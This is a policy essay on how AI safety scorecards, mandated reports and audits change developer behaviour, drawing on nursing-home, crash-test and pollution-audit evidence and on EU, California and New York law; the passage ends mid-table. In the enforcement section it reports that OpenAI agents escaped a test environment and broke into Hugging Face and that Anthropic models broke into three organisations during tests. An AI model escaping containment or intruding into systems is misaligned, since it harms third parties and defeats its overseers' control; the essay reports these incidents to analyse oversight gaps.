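If a scorecard measures refusals, its publisher can find out whether a developer trained its model on the test questions by asking new ones. If the developer instead moved researchers from unscored work to refusal training, the model will do well on the new questions too, because its refusals have improved. A publisher who finds no gaming therefore can't rule out that effort has moved away from unscored work. To detect that, someone has to examine the work the scorecard leaves out.

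Goodhart's law can make a measure less reliable without making it harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error, and work out what happens to true quality as the score gets very high. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, and quality has twice the variance of the error, then true quality among extremely high scorers is about two-thirds of the score, with both measured from their averages. The top scorers are good, but the differences between their scores are almost no help in telling which is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of the law.

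The "strong" form appears in an example where the error is occasionally enormous and large errors tend to go with low quality, so the worst performers get the highest scores. Something similar could happen if a loophole in a test let a poor model score far above a good one. Neither example includes anyone who deliberately manipulates the score, and a developer looking for loopholes could make the damage from errors worse.

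### What nursing homes did when only some measures were public

American nursing homes provide some of the most direct evidence on whether scores displace unscored work, because the government published comparable figures for only part of what it knew. In April 2002 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, began publishing quality measures for every home in six states, including the share of residents confined to bed. It extended the policy nationwide in November. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home, far more than the new measures covered. Families could look up the inspectors' findings, but found them hard to compare.

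*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes improved on the published quality measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. It found no evidence that they cut staff or other inputs to care, which suggests that they mostly shifted effort towards the published measures. Consumers also began to respond to those measures, which gave the homes a reason to focus on them.

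Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, has more detail on how this happened. Lu studied 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Some visits came before April and others after, so Lu could make a difference-in-differences comparison between homes in the six early states and the rest. Before April, the number of citations had followed similar trends in both groups.

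Two of the five published measures in the study clearly improved. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, for example, fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%. But inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per inspection than they otherwise would have. The extra citations concerned residents' quality of life and the running of the home. Citations for unpublished aspects of nursing care hardly changed.

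Lu explains the difference in the same terms as the model above. Some unpublished aspects of nursing care have a lot in common with the published ones, so they benefit when a home improves the published ones, and this may make up for the nurses' time they lose. Residents' quality of life benefits less. In the model's terms, g was close to zero for some unpublished work and positive for the rest.

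A home could also have gamed its figures by admitting healthier people. Lu (2023), in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, told a US Senate committee that this "cherry picking" is a separate danger from "teaching to the test", her term for neglecting what the government does not publish. In the companion paper she found no significant change in residents' health, and CMS adjusted the published measures for differences between residents. The evidence therefore suggests that homes shifted effort away from unpublished work. Nonprofit homes responded in the same way as for-profit homes, so a charitable purpose did not prevent the shift.

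This evidence covers only the first few months of the policy. Inspectors in the six states might have become stricter at the same time, although in that case citations for nursing care should probably have gone up too. A rise in citations also doesn't prove that residents were worse off overall. Lu points out that the published measures may have mattered most for their health, in which case the homes were making better use of limited resources.

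Records of patients recovering in 13,683 nursing homes after a hospital stay, from 1999 to 2005, suggest that both published and unpublished aspects of clinical care improved on average after publication began. But facilities with low scores on the published measures improved significantly less on the unpublished ones, or got worse. They also cut their professional nursing hours by more than high-scoring facilities did.

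These findings partly conflict with Lu's, but they cover different things. The patient records cover clinical care, where Lu did not find much deterioration either, but not most of the quality-of-life and administration problems for which inspectors cited homes. The records also span a much longer period, which gave homes time to hire and reorganise. But every state had the policy from November 2002, so it is harder to tell whether care would have improved without it.

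The results suggest that scoring did draw effort away from unscored work, but that this depended on the task and on how stretched the home's staff were. An AI developer with a few overworked safety staff would be more at risk of this than one that could easily hire more.

### The passenger side of the car and the refinery

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by American insurers, publishes crash-test ratings that carmakers take seriously. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating of "good". The institute then tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. In its 2016 results, only one would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger.

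This shows that the score improved the tested side much more than the untested one, but it does not show displacement. The passenger side may have been just as weak before 2012. If so, carmakers improved the tested side more without taking anything away from passengers, which is what the model predicts when g is close to zero. Someone who took the rating as a measure of the whole car would still have been misled, as could someone who takes a refusal rate as a measure of a whole model.

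The oil company BP shows another way a good score can lead to neglect. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, examined BP's five American refineries and concluded in 2007 that the company had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. The risk of an explosion depends more on things like corroded pipes and faulty alarms, so it can be high even at a refinery with few injuries.

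In this case, managers who thought the refineries were safe had less reason to pay for maintaining the pipes. In the two-task model, this is a fall in b2, the value that the company itself places on unscored work, and it reduces maintenance even if the work on injuries takes no staff away from it. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its executives took a high refusal rate as evidence that they could keep control of a more capable model.

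The BP case is weaker evidence about scorecards than the nursing home case. The injury rate was largely the company's own measure of itself rather than a grade from outsiders, and cost-cutting could have led to poor maintenance whatever managers measured. But the BP case is a warning to publishers that score common failures and leave out rare disasters.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy for displacement is to score more of the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating the passenger side in 2017, which required crashing another car for each model it tested. In 2008, CMS introduced a five-star rating for nursing homes that relies heavily on inspectors' citations, so much of the work that homes had neglected in 2002 now counted towards a prominent score.

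Adding indicators for unscored work only helps if the publisher can measure that work. Asking companies about server security in a survey, for example, would mostly reward them for describing it well. Extra indicators also take time away from safety work when a company's safety staff have to answer a longer questionnaire.

As AI agents gain tools, the number of things to check may grow faster than anyone can add checks. Wang and Huang assume that every tool an agent can use needs at least one check, and that many pairs of tools need another because they can go wrong in combination. If every pair needs one, an agent with 10 tools needs 55 checks and an agent with 20 tools needs 210. The true number depends on how many pairs interact, but a publisher's budget would have to grow much faster than the number of tools to keep up.

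More indicators also give companies more to game. Nursing homes had a strong reason to look good during inspections once the results counted for so much. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper, reports that homes improve several core aspects of care for an inspection and lose nearly all of the improvement as soon as the inspection ends. The ratings still help predict which homes are better, but they are unlikely to show how good any home normally is.

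A scorecard's publisher can reduce this problem by making it harder for companies to predict what it will check, or when. Nursing-home inspectors arrive unannounced, but usually about a year after their last visit, so managers can guess when to expect them. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low.

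Gandhi and colleagues used these patterns to model how homes would respond to other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection currently saves about 851 lives a year. Keeping the same number of inspections but making their timing unpredictable would save 12.2% more, or about 104 lives. But some homes would go longer without a visit, so regulators would have 2.6% less information about quality in an average week. Inspecting 25% more often would save 25.3% more lives, but state agencies already struggle to carry out required inspections. These are predictions from a model, since no one has tried the unpredictable schedule.

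The publisher of an AI scorecard could collect evidence on an unannounced date. Developers could then no longer time their publications for the deadline, although some grades would rest on older evidence than others.

Keeping indicators secret or rotating them applies the same idea to the choice of tasks, and can reduce displacement as well as gaming. Suppose the developer in the model knows the publisher will score one of its two tasks, with an equal chance of each. The expected reward is then 0.2 for each task instead of 0.4 for one of them. With g at 0.5, the developer does 0.8 units of each task. The total is 1.6, the same as when it knew which task would count, but neither task falls below its original level of 0.67.

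A lottery would not help with work that outsiders cannot see, because the publisher still has to be able to measure both tasks. A lottery also makes grades hard to compare from year to year, since a company's grade might rise only because the indicators changed. Keeping the indicators secret takes away a list of good practice that some companies could use, and a company with a poor grade may suspect that the publisher picked indicators to suit its rivals. Keeping test questions secret, as FAR.AI does with some of its attacks, is probably easier to justify than keeping secret which policies a company should have. Companies can know that a scorecard measures resistance to attack without knowing every attack.

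Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, so that errors in one partly cancel out errors in another. They leave the best way to do this to future research. Combining measures would help little if they all shared a loophole, or if none covered the neglected work.

A publisher could also weaken the reward, the most direct remedy implied by Holmstrom and Milgrom, by publishing broad bands instead of a ranking or by dropping the overall grade. In the model with competing tasks, halving the reward from 0.4 to 0.2 raises unscored work from 0.40 to 0.53 but reduces scored work from 1.20 to 0.93. At a company that does no unscored work, a weaker reward only reduces safety work. Publishers also have limited control over the reward, because a journalist can turn broad bands back into a ranking and a large customer can decide for itself how much a grade matters.

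The form of the reward may matter as much as its size. Schemes that pay nursing homes for good performance reduced deficiencies more when they paid only homes with few or no severe deficiencies than when they counted deficiencies as one part of an overall score. Scorecard designers could similarly give high grades only to companies that let an independent auditor check their servers. Companies could not then make up for weak security with better disclosure. But they would have to trust the auditor with sensitive information, and once they had passed they would have little reason to improve further.

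Developers can also protect unscored work themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that nobody neglects the second to earn a strong reward for the first. A developer could give server security its own staff and a budget that the team responsible for outside testing cannot use. But the security engineers could then no longer help out before a launch, and executives would have to resist reassigning them when a grade was at stake.

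## The case that scores and mandated reports change documents more than work

People who grade AI developers mostly rely on reading what the companies publish, so the easiest way for a company to raise its grade is often to write a better document. A lawyer and a policy analyst could produce a good whistleblowing policy in a few weeks, but convincing engineers that they can use it without damaging their careers could take years.

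Meta is an example of how far a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise it) and for suppressing dissent in other ways. The reviewers could probably weigh this conduct against the policy only because the dispute had become public.

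On this view, scorecards and mandated reports mostly change what companies write about their safety work, without adding much to that work or displacing it. A fuller document may mean that the company has started new work, that it is describing work it already did, or that it is describing things hardly anyone at the company does. Someone who only reads the document usually can't tell which. An honest description of existing work makes a grade more accurate, but it doesn't make the models any safer.

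### Offices and policies that leave daily work alone

*Symbolic compliance* means adopting the documents and offices that a rule requires without changing daily practice. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why so many organisations have similar departments, plans and procedures. They argued that organisations often adopt these because funders, regulators and professional bodies expect them of any respectable organisation, rather than to become more efficient, which was the usual explanation. Following every official procedure could get in the way of the work, so organisations keep procedures and work separate, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Organisations also avoid inspecting the work too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith, which lets them maintain this separation without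 anyone having to lie.

Lauren Edelman applied this to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights legislation. The legislation banned employment discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which they could point to as proof of good intentions whether or not they hired or promoted anyone differently. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated such offices and rules as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

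AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody can yet specify what counts as adequate care with a frontier model. A regulator with no better standard may accept whatever the leading companies' frameworks have in common.

But some offices do change practice. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity measures led to more women and black people in management. Diversity training did little, and so did rating managers on diversity. Employers that made particular people responsible for results, such as a committee or someone in a full-time post, saw the broadest gains.

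The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on giving people responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A company could meet the first requirement with an organisation chart, but computing power is harder to fake because an official could ask how much of it the risk team used. The Commission's guidance has a detailed checklist only for dividing up the responsibilities, because the Commission thinks developers most need clarification there.

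Symbolic compliance differs from displacement because unscored work doesn't have to fall. The engineers protecting the servers and the people supporting outside testers carry on as before. In the two-task model, the reward is for a document instead of either task, so the amounts of scored and unscored work stay the same. But if safety researchers have to write the documents, they have less time for one task or the other. Symbolic compliance overlaps with gaming when a grade is meant to measure what a company does, although the people who wrote the policy may sincerely intend to follow it.

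Displacement and symbolic compliance also have different remedies. Adding indicators can reduce displacement, but a company that complies symbolically will respond to each new indicator with another document, so someone has to compare the documents with what happens at the company.

### What the published documents show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, 12 developers had published one, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company would update the policy. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Seven included plans to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. The elements that could cost a company most were therefore less common than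 those about process. METR counted only whether a framework covered each element, and an intention to explore outside oversight could count as accountability.

The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It said these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clear authority to make decisions. It was unclear, for instance, which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

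The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the laws prompted at least some of the new text. The companies' models were also becoming much more capable, which alone would have been a reason to revise the frameworks. The missing numbers also have more than one possible explanation. Microsoft argues in its framework, which METR quotes, that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Nor do numbers guarantee a strong framework. METR noted that xAI relied more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most developers, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave its framework a D and found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

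A test report can also contain many results without supporting its conclusion. On AI Lab Watch in 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman announced a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which he called "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals" that he knew of. His *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results that often looked strong, but usually did not explain why these results meant that the models were safe. If a model answers questions about viruses as well as an expert, for example, readers need to know what the company thinks the model still cannot do, and which result would have changed the company's conclusion.

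Stein-Perlman also thought the companies did not try hard enough to draw out their models' abilities, and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. Some of this may have improved, since a year later the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for strong elicitation when testing whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research autonomously.

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For protecting model weights,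 the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Those 11 companies might still have had excellent security. Their promise to protect their weights didn't require them to publish how they did it, and a description of their defences could help a thief. Some of them hardly developed models. Three of the 30 indicators concerned weight security, so a company that scored zero on them could have raised its overall score by ten percentage points just by documenting what it already did.

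Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA were among the 11. A year later, METR found that all three had frameworks that covered the security of model weights. The change might reflect new security work, a first description of old work, or just a plan. Together, the two studies show that the documents changed, but not whether the companies' servers became more secure.

The White House study also cannot show what difference the commitments made, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such commitments could publish a report six months later on what they had done about each one, partly to show whether anything had changed. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

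### What the laws require

Laws now make many of these documents compulsory. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must test these models, reduce the risks, protect their weights and report serious incidents.

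The safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a developer can comply in some other way. A company that follows the code writes a framework for managing risk and a separate report on each model, and gives both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It has to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Office with documents that no scorecard reviewer reads.

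California's SB 53 relies more on the public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, as quoted by METR, says these large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

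New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess these developers and write annual reports. The table compares these laws with the EU's rules.

| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
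| Main documents | Safety framework, report on each model | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | Safety framework |
| Main readers | AI Office | The public, Office of Emergency Services | The public, Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

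Illinois has enacted its own law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says that it, like the laws in California and New York, is built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to a legal commentary published by Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Illinois law differs by requiring a yearly outside audit and explicitly covering a model's development as well as its release.

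These documents are hard to compare. Under SB 53, each company describes how it defines its own thresholds, so companies with strict and loose thresholds can both comply. The EU code is more demanding here because a developer must define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, but each developer still chooses its own levels. Readers can check fairly easily whether two frameworks cover the same topics, but not whether the companies are equally careful. The AI Office can compare developers more easily because it receives fuller documents in a common structure, but the code does not require it to publish a comparison. New York's annual reports could eventually provide one.

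Politics helps explain why California left so much to the companies. SB 53 replaced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new bill left out much of the old one, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to write detailed rules under the law, and had the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature instead. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

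Supporters of SB 53 would say that a law can succeed even if it mainly produces documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Legislators need better information before they decide, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. On this account, a company partly fulfils the law's purpose by truthfully describing its existing practices, but makes the evidence worse if it describes practices it does not follow.

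### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office began using its powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release.

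Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of the content used to train their models nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office about complying. The Act has required this summary since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish one for models that were already on the market when the duty began. Some of these companies may therefore not have broken any rule yet. Still, their failure to publish counts against the view that reporting laws at least change documents, because a year of legal duty without fines had not led them to publish a summary.

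In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had published safety frameworks, and they received the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index that month. These incidents show that a developer can have good published policies and still have serious failures of control. They do not show that developers with lower grades were safer, since those developers may have had less capable models or disclosed less.

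*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office sent them more questions in early November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which limits what even an honest company can report.

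*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists what the Commission wanted to find out, including how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The last question is about work as well as documents, although the companies will again answer it with documents.

By early December the Commission had only requested information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. One obstacle is that the AI Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If it can't, the safety reports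 the Act requires may not cover the stage at which the incidents occurred.

California has a similar gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. This is probably because the law's definition of a reportable incident includes losing control of a model if it causes death or injury, but generally excludes a break-in that damages only another company's systems. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published wider recommendations for AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

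There is little evidence yet of what the first mandated reports changed inside companies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, but the summary will combine and anonymise them, so readers will not be able to compare developers.

### Holding a company to its own words

A document that a company wrote only for show can still change work later, because regulators, courts, employees and auditors can compare the company's conduct with its published promises. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the United States, even a promise that no AI law requires can create liability, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers.

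How much this worries a company depends partly on the fine. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns in about 53 minutes. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual revenue, would cost the same developer $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Being unable to sell a model in Europe could cost far more than a fine. In California, a company might worry less about the penalty than about the embarrassment of losing a case, or about private lawsuits that could use its framework as evidence.

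The threat of liability also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to consider appropriate safeguards commits a company to almost nothing, so it is much harder to break than a promise to halt a release when a model passes a specific test. Companies can lower their standards later, too. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and several leading developers have already weakened their pledges to pause development.

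An early dispute under SB 53 was about this sort of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, but it denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project would have had little to base its complaint on without the published framework, but the ambiguous wording, which OpenAI had written itself, also gave the company a defence.

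Employees can compare the document with practices that outsiders never see. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. SB 53 has its own protections for them, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that nobody is following the framework may fall outside that group. That engineer might still be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a statute. SB 53 makes the general law more useful because it makes a breach of the framework a violation.

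### Outside auditors

Few employees will risk their careers to check a framework, so many people want professionals to do it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could examine the server security that the Future of Life Institute cannot grade. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, read records of its decisions and interview its staff. An auditor with this access could notice symbolic compliance and also displacement, such as a shift of computing power from unscored research to refusal training.

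Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more access and a broader view of the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an audit should be better at catching a company that has neglected its own policy than one determined to hide something.

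Audits can also become symbolic. Under Goodhart's law, a clean audit becomes less informative once contracts or insurance depend on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and want to protect the criteria against gaming. They recommend letting auditors set their own measures instead of just confirming those a company has chosen, and withdrawing findings automatically when a model or its safeguards change too much. They also want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own framework would have to pass a company with a vague one.

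A developer that chooses and pays its auditor also gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, an official body to oversee auditors, and research into other ways of paying them. Some of these researchers could gain from a market in audits because they work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, though this work also means they know the practical difficulties.

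An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. More accurate reports therefore led to real changes where a regulator could punish factories over the limit.

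AI developers could pay into a similar fund. But rechecking a chimney is much easier than rechecking whether staff feel free to delay a launch, and there are so few developers and qualified auditors that they would soon get to know each other even if auditors were assigned at random. People already move between organisations in this field. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would help keep auditors independent but make qualified ones even scarcer.

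Two California bills from 2025 addressed parts of this problem. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditor misconduct. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits, although a required audit can still be weak if developers choose the auditor.

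Governments could also do some of the checking themselves, so that developers would not be paying for it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the most demanding EU duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is already developing secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Such tests could show whether a model behaves as its developer claims, but officials would still need access to the company to find out whether anyone there has the power to stop a launch.

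## What AI developers did after they were scored

If scorecards change what AI developers do, the change should show up first in the work being scored. The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. A good part of both the rise and the fall comes from changes the index's researchers made to how they collect information and which companies they include, so the scores overstate how much companies opened up soon after their first score and then closed again.

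### The rise in transparency scores

In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for information that ten developers had published about their main models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators and the same standards for earning a point, but relied on companies to report on themselves. The researchers approached 19 companies, and 14 agreed. They then spent several weeks discussing the scores with the companies by email and video call. Companies could add previously unpublished information if the researchers could make it public.

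Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this information was too vague to earn a point, but the rest raised the average score by 14.2 points, about two-thirds of the total rise. Changes to the list of companies contributed much less, since the eight developers scored in both editions gained 19 points on average. Some of the rest may have come from public information that the researchers had missed in 2023.

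Nearly three-quarters of those eight developers' combined gain came from three of them: AI21 Labs, Amazon, and a partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. OpenAI gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. A transparency index should reward such candour, but OpenAI did no extra safety work to earn the point.

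Much of the other new information also described things companies had already done. The largest share concerned the people who produce training data, mainly because several companies said they did not hire outside workers for this. Writer, which sells models to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a short document describing a model, for a model the researchers had scored the year before.

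Companies disclosed less where a point would have required more work. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five reported an evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four an evaluation of deliberate misuse. Seven of the eight returning developers gained no points on the indicators about reducing a model's risks. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they had the missing information but wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. Others said they did not have it and would find it expensive to produce. A scorecard can lead to new work only when a company lacks the information, and companies seem mostly not to have pursued those points.

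In the 2024 edition, the eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 were only one point ahead of the six newcomers, at about 58.5 to 57.5. The gap should have been much larger if the 2023 score had changed companies' habits, so taking part in 2024 seems to have mattered more than having an earlier score. The comparison is rough, because the newcomers could read the 2023 indicators before they wrote their reports. Three of the six newcomers also released their models' weights, compared with three of the eight returning developers, and companies that did so tended to score higher. Cohere and Inflection, which were scored in 2023, declined to take part in 2024.

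An earlier audit of face recognition, which Bommasani and colleagues used as a model for this comparison, had a much clearer result. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three systems and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not included. The original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those found in the first audit.

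This is some of the best evidence that a public score can improve an AI product, not just its documentation. All five companies could use the same advances in technology, so general progress does not easily explain the difference. But nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos' systems the first time, and they may have improved from a worse start. Engineers could also see exactly what they had to fix, and outsiders could check the fixes by rerunning the test, which is true of few indicators on today's company scorecards.

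### The fall in transparency scores

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 old ones and left nine unchanged. Some requirements became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Other requirements became easier to meet, as a developer could name its five largest sources of data instead of all of them, and could sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier held the information.

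The list of companies also changed. The five developers that left the index averaged about 63 points in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 in 2025. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, compared with all 14 in 2024. The table removes the effects of these two changes one at a time, using the companies' published scores.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
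|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
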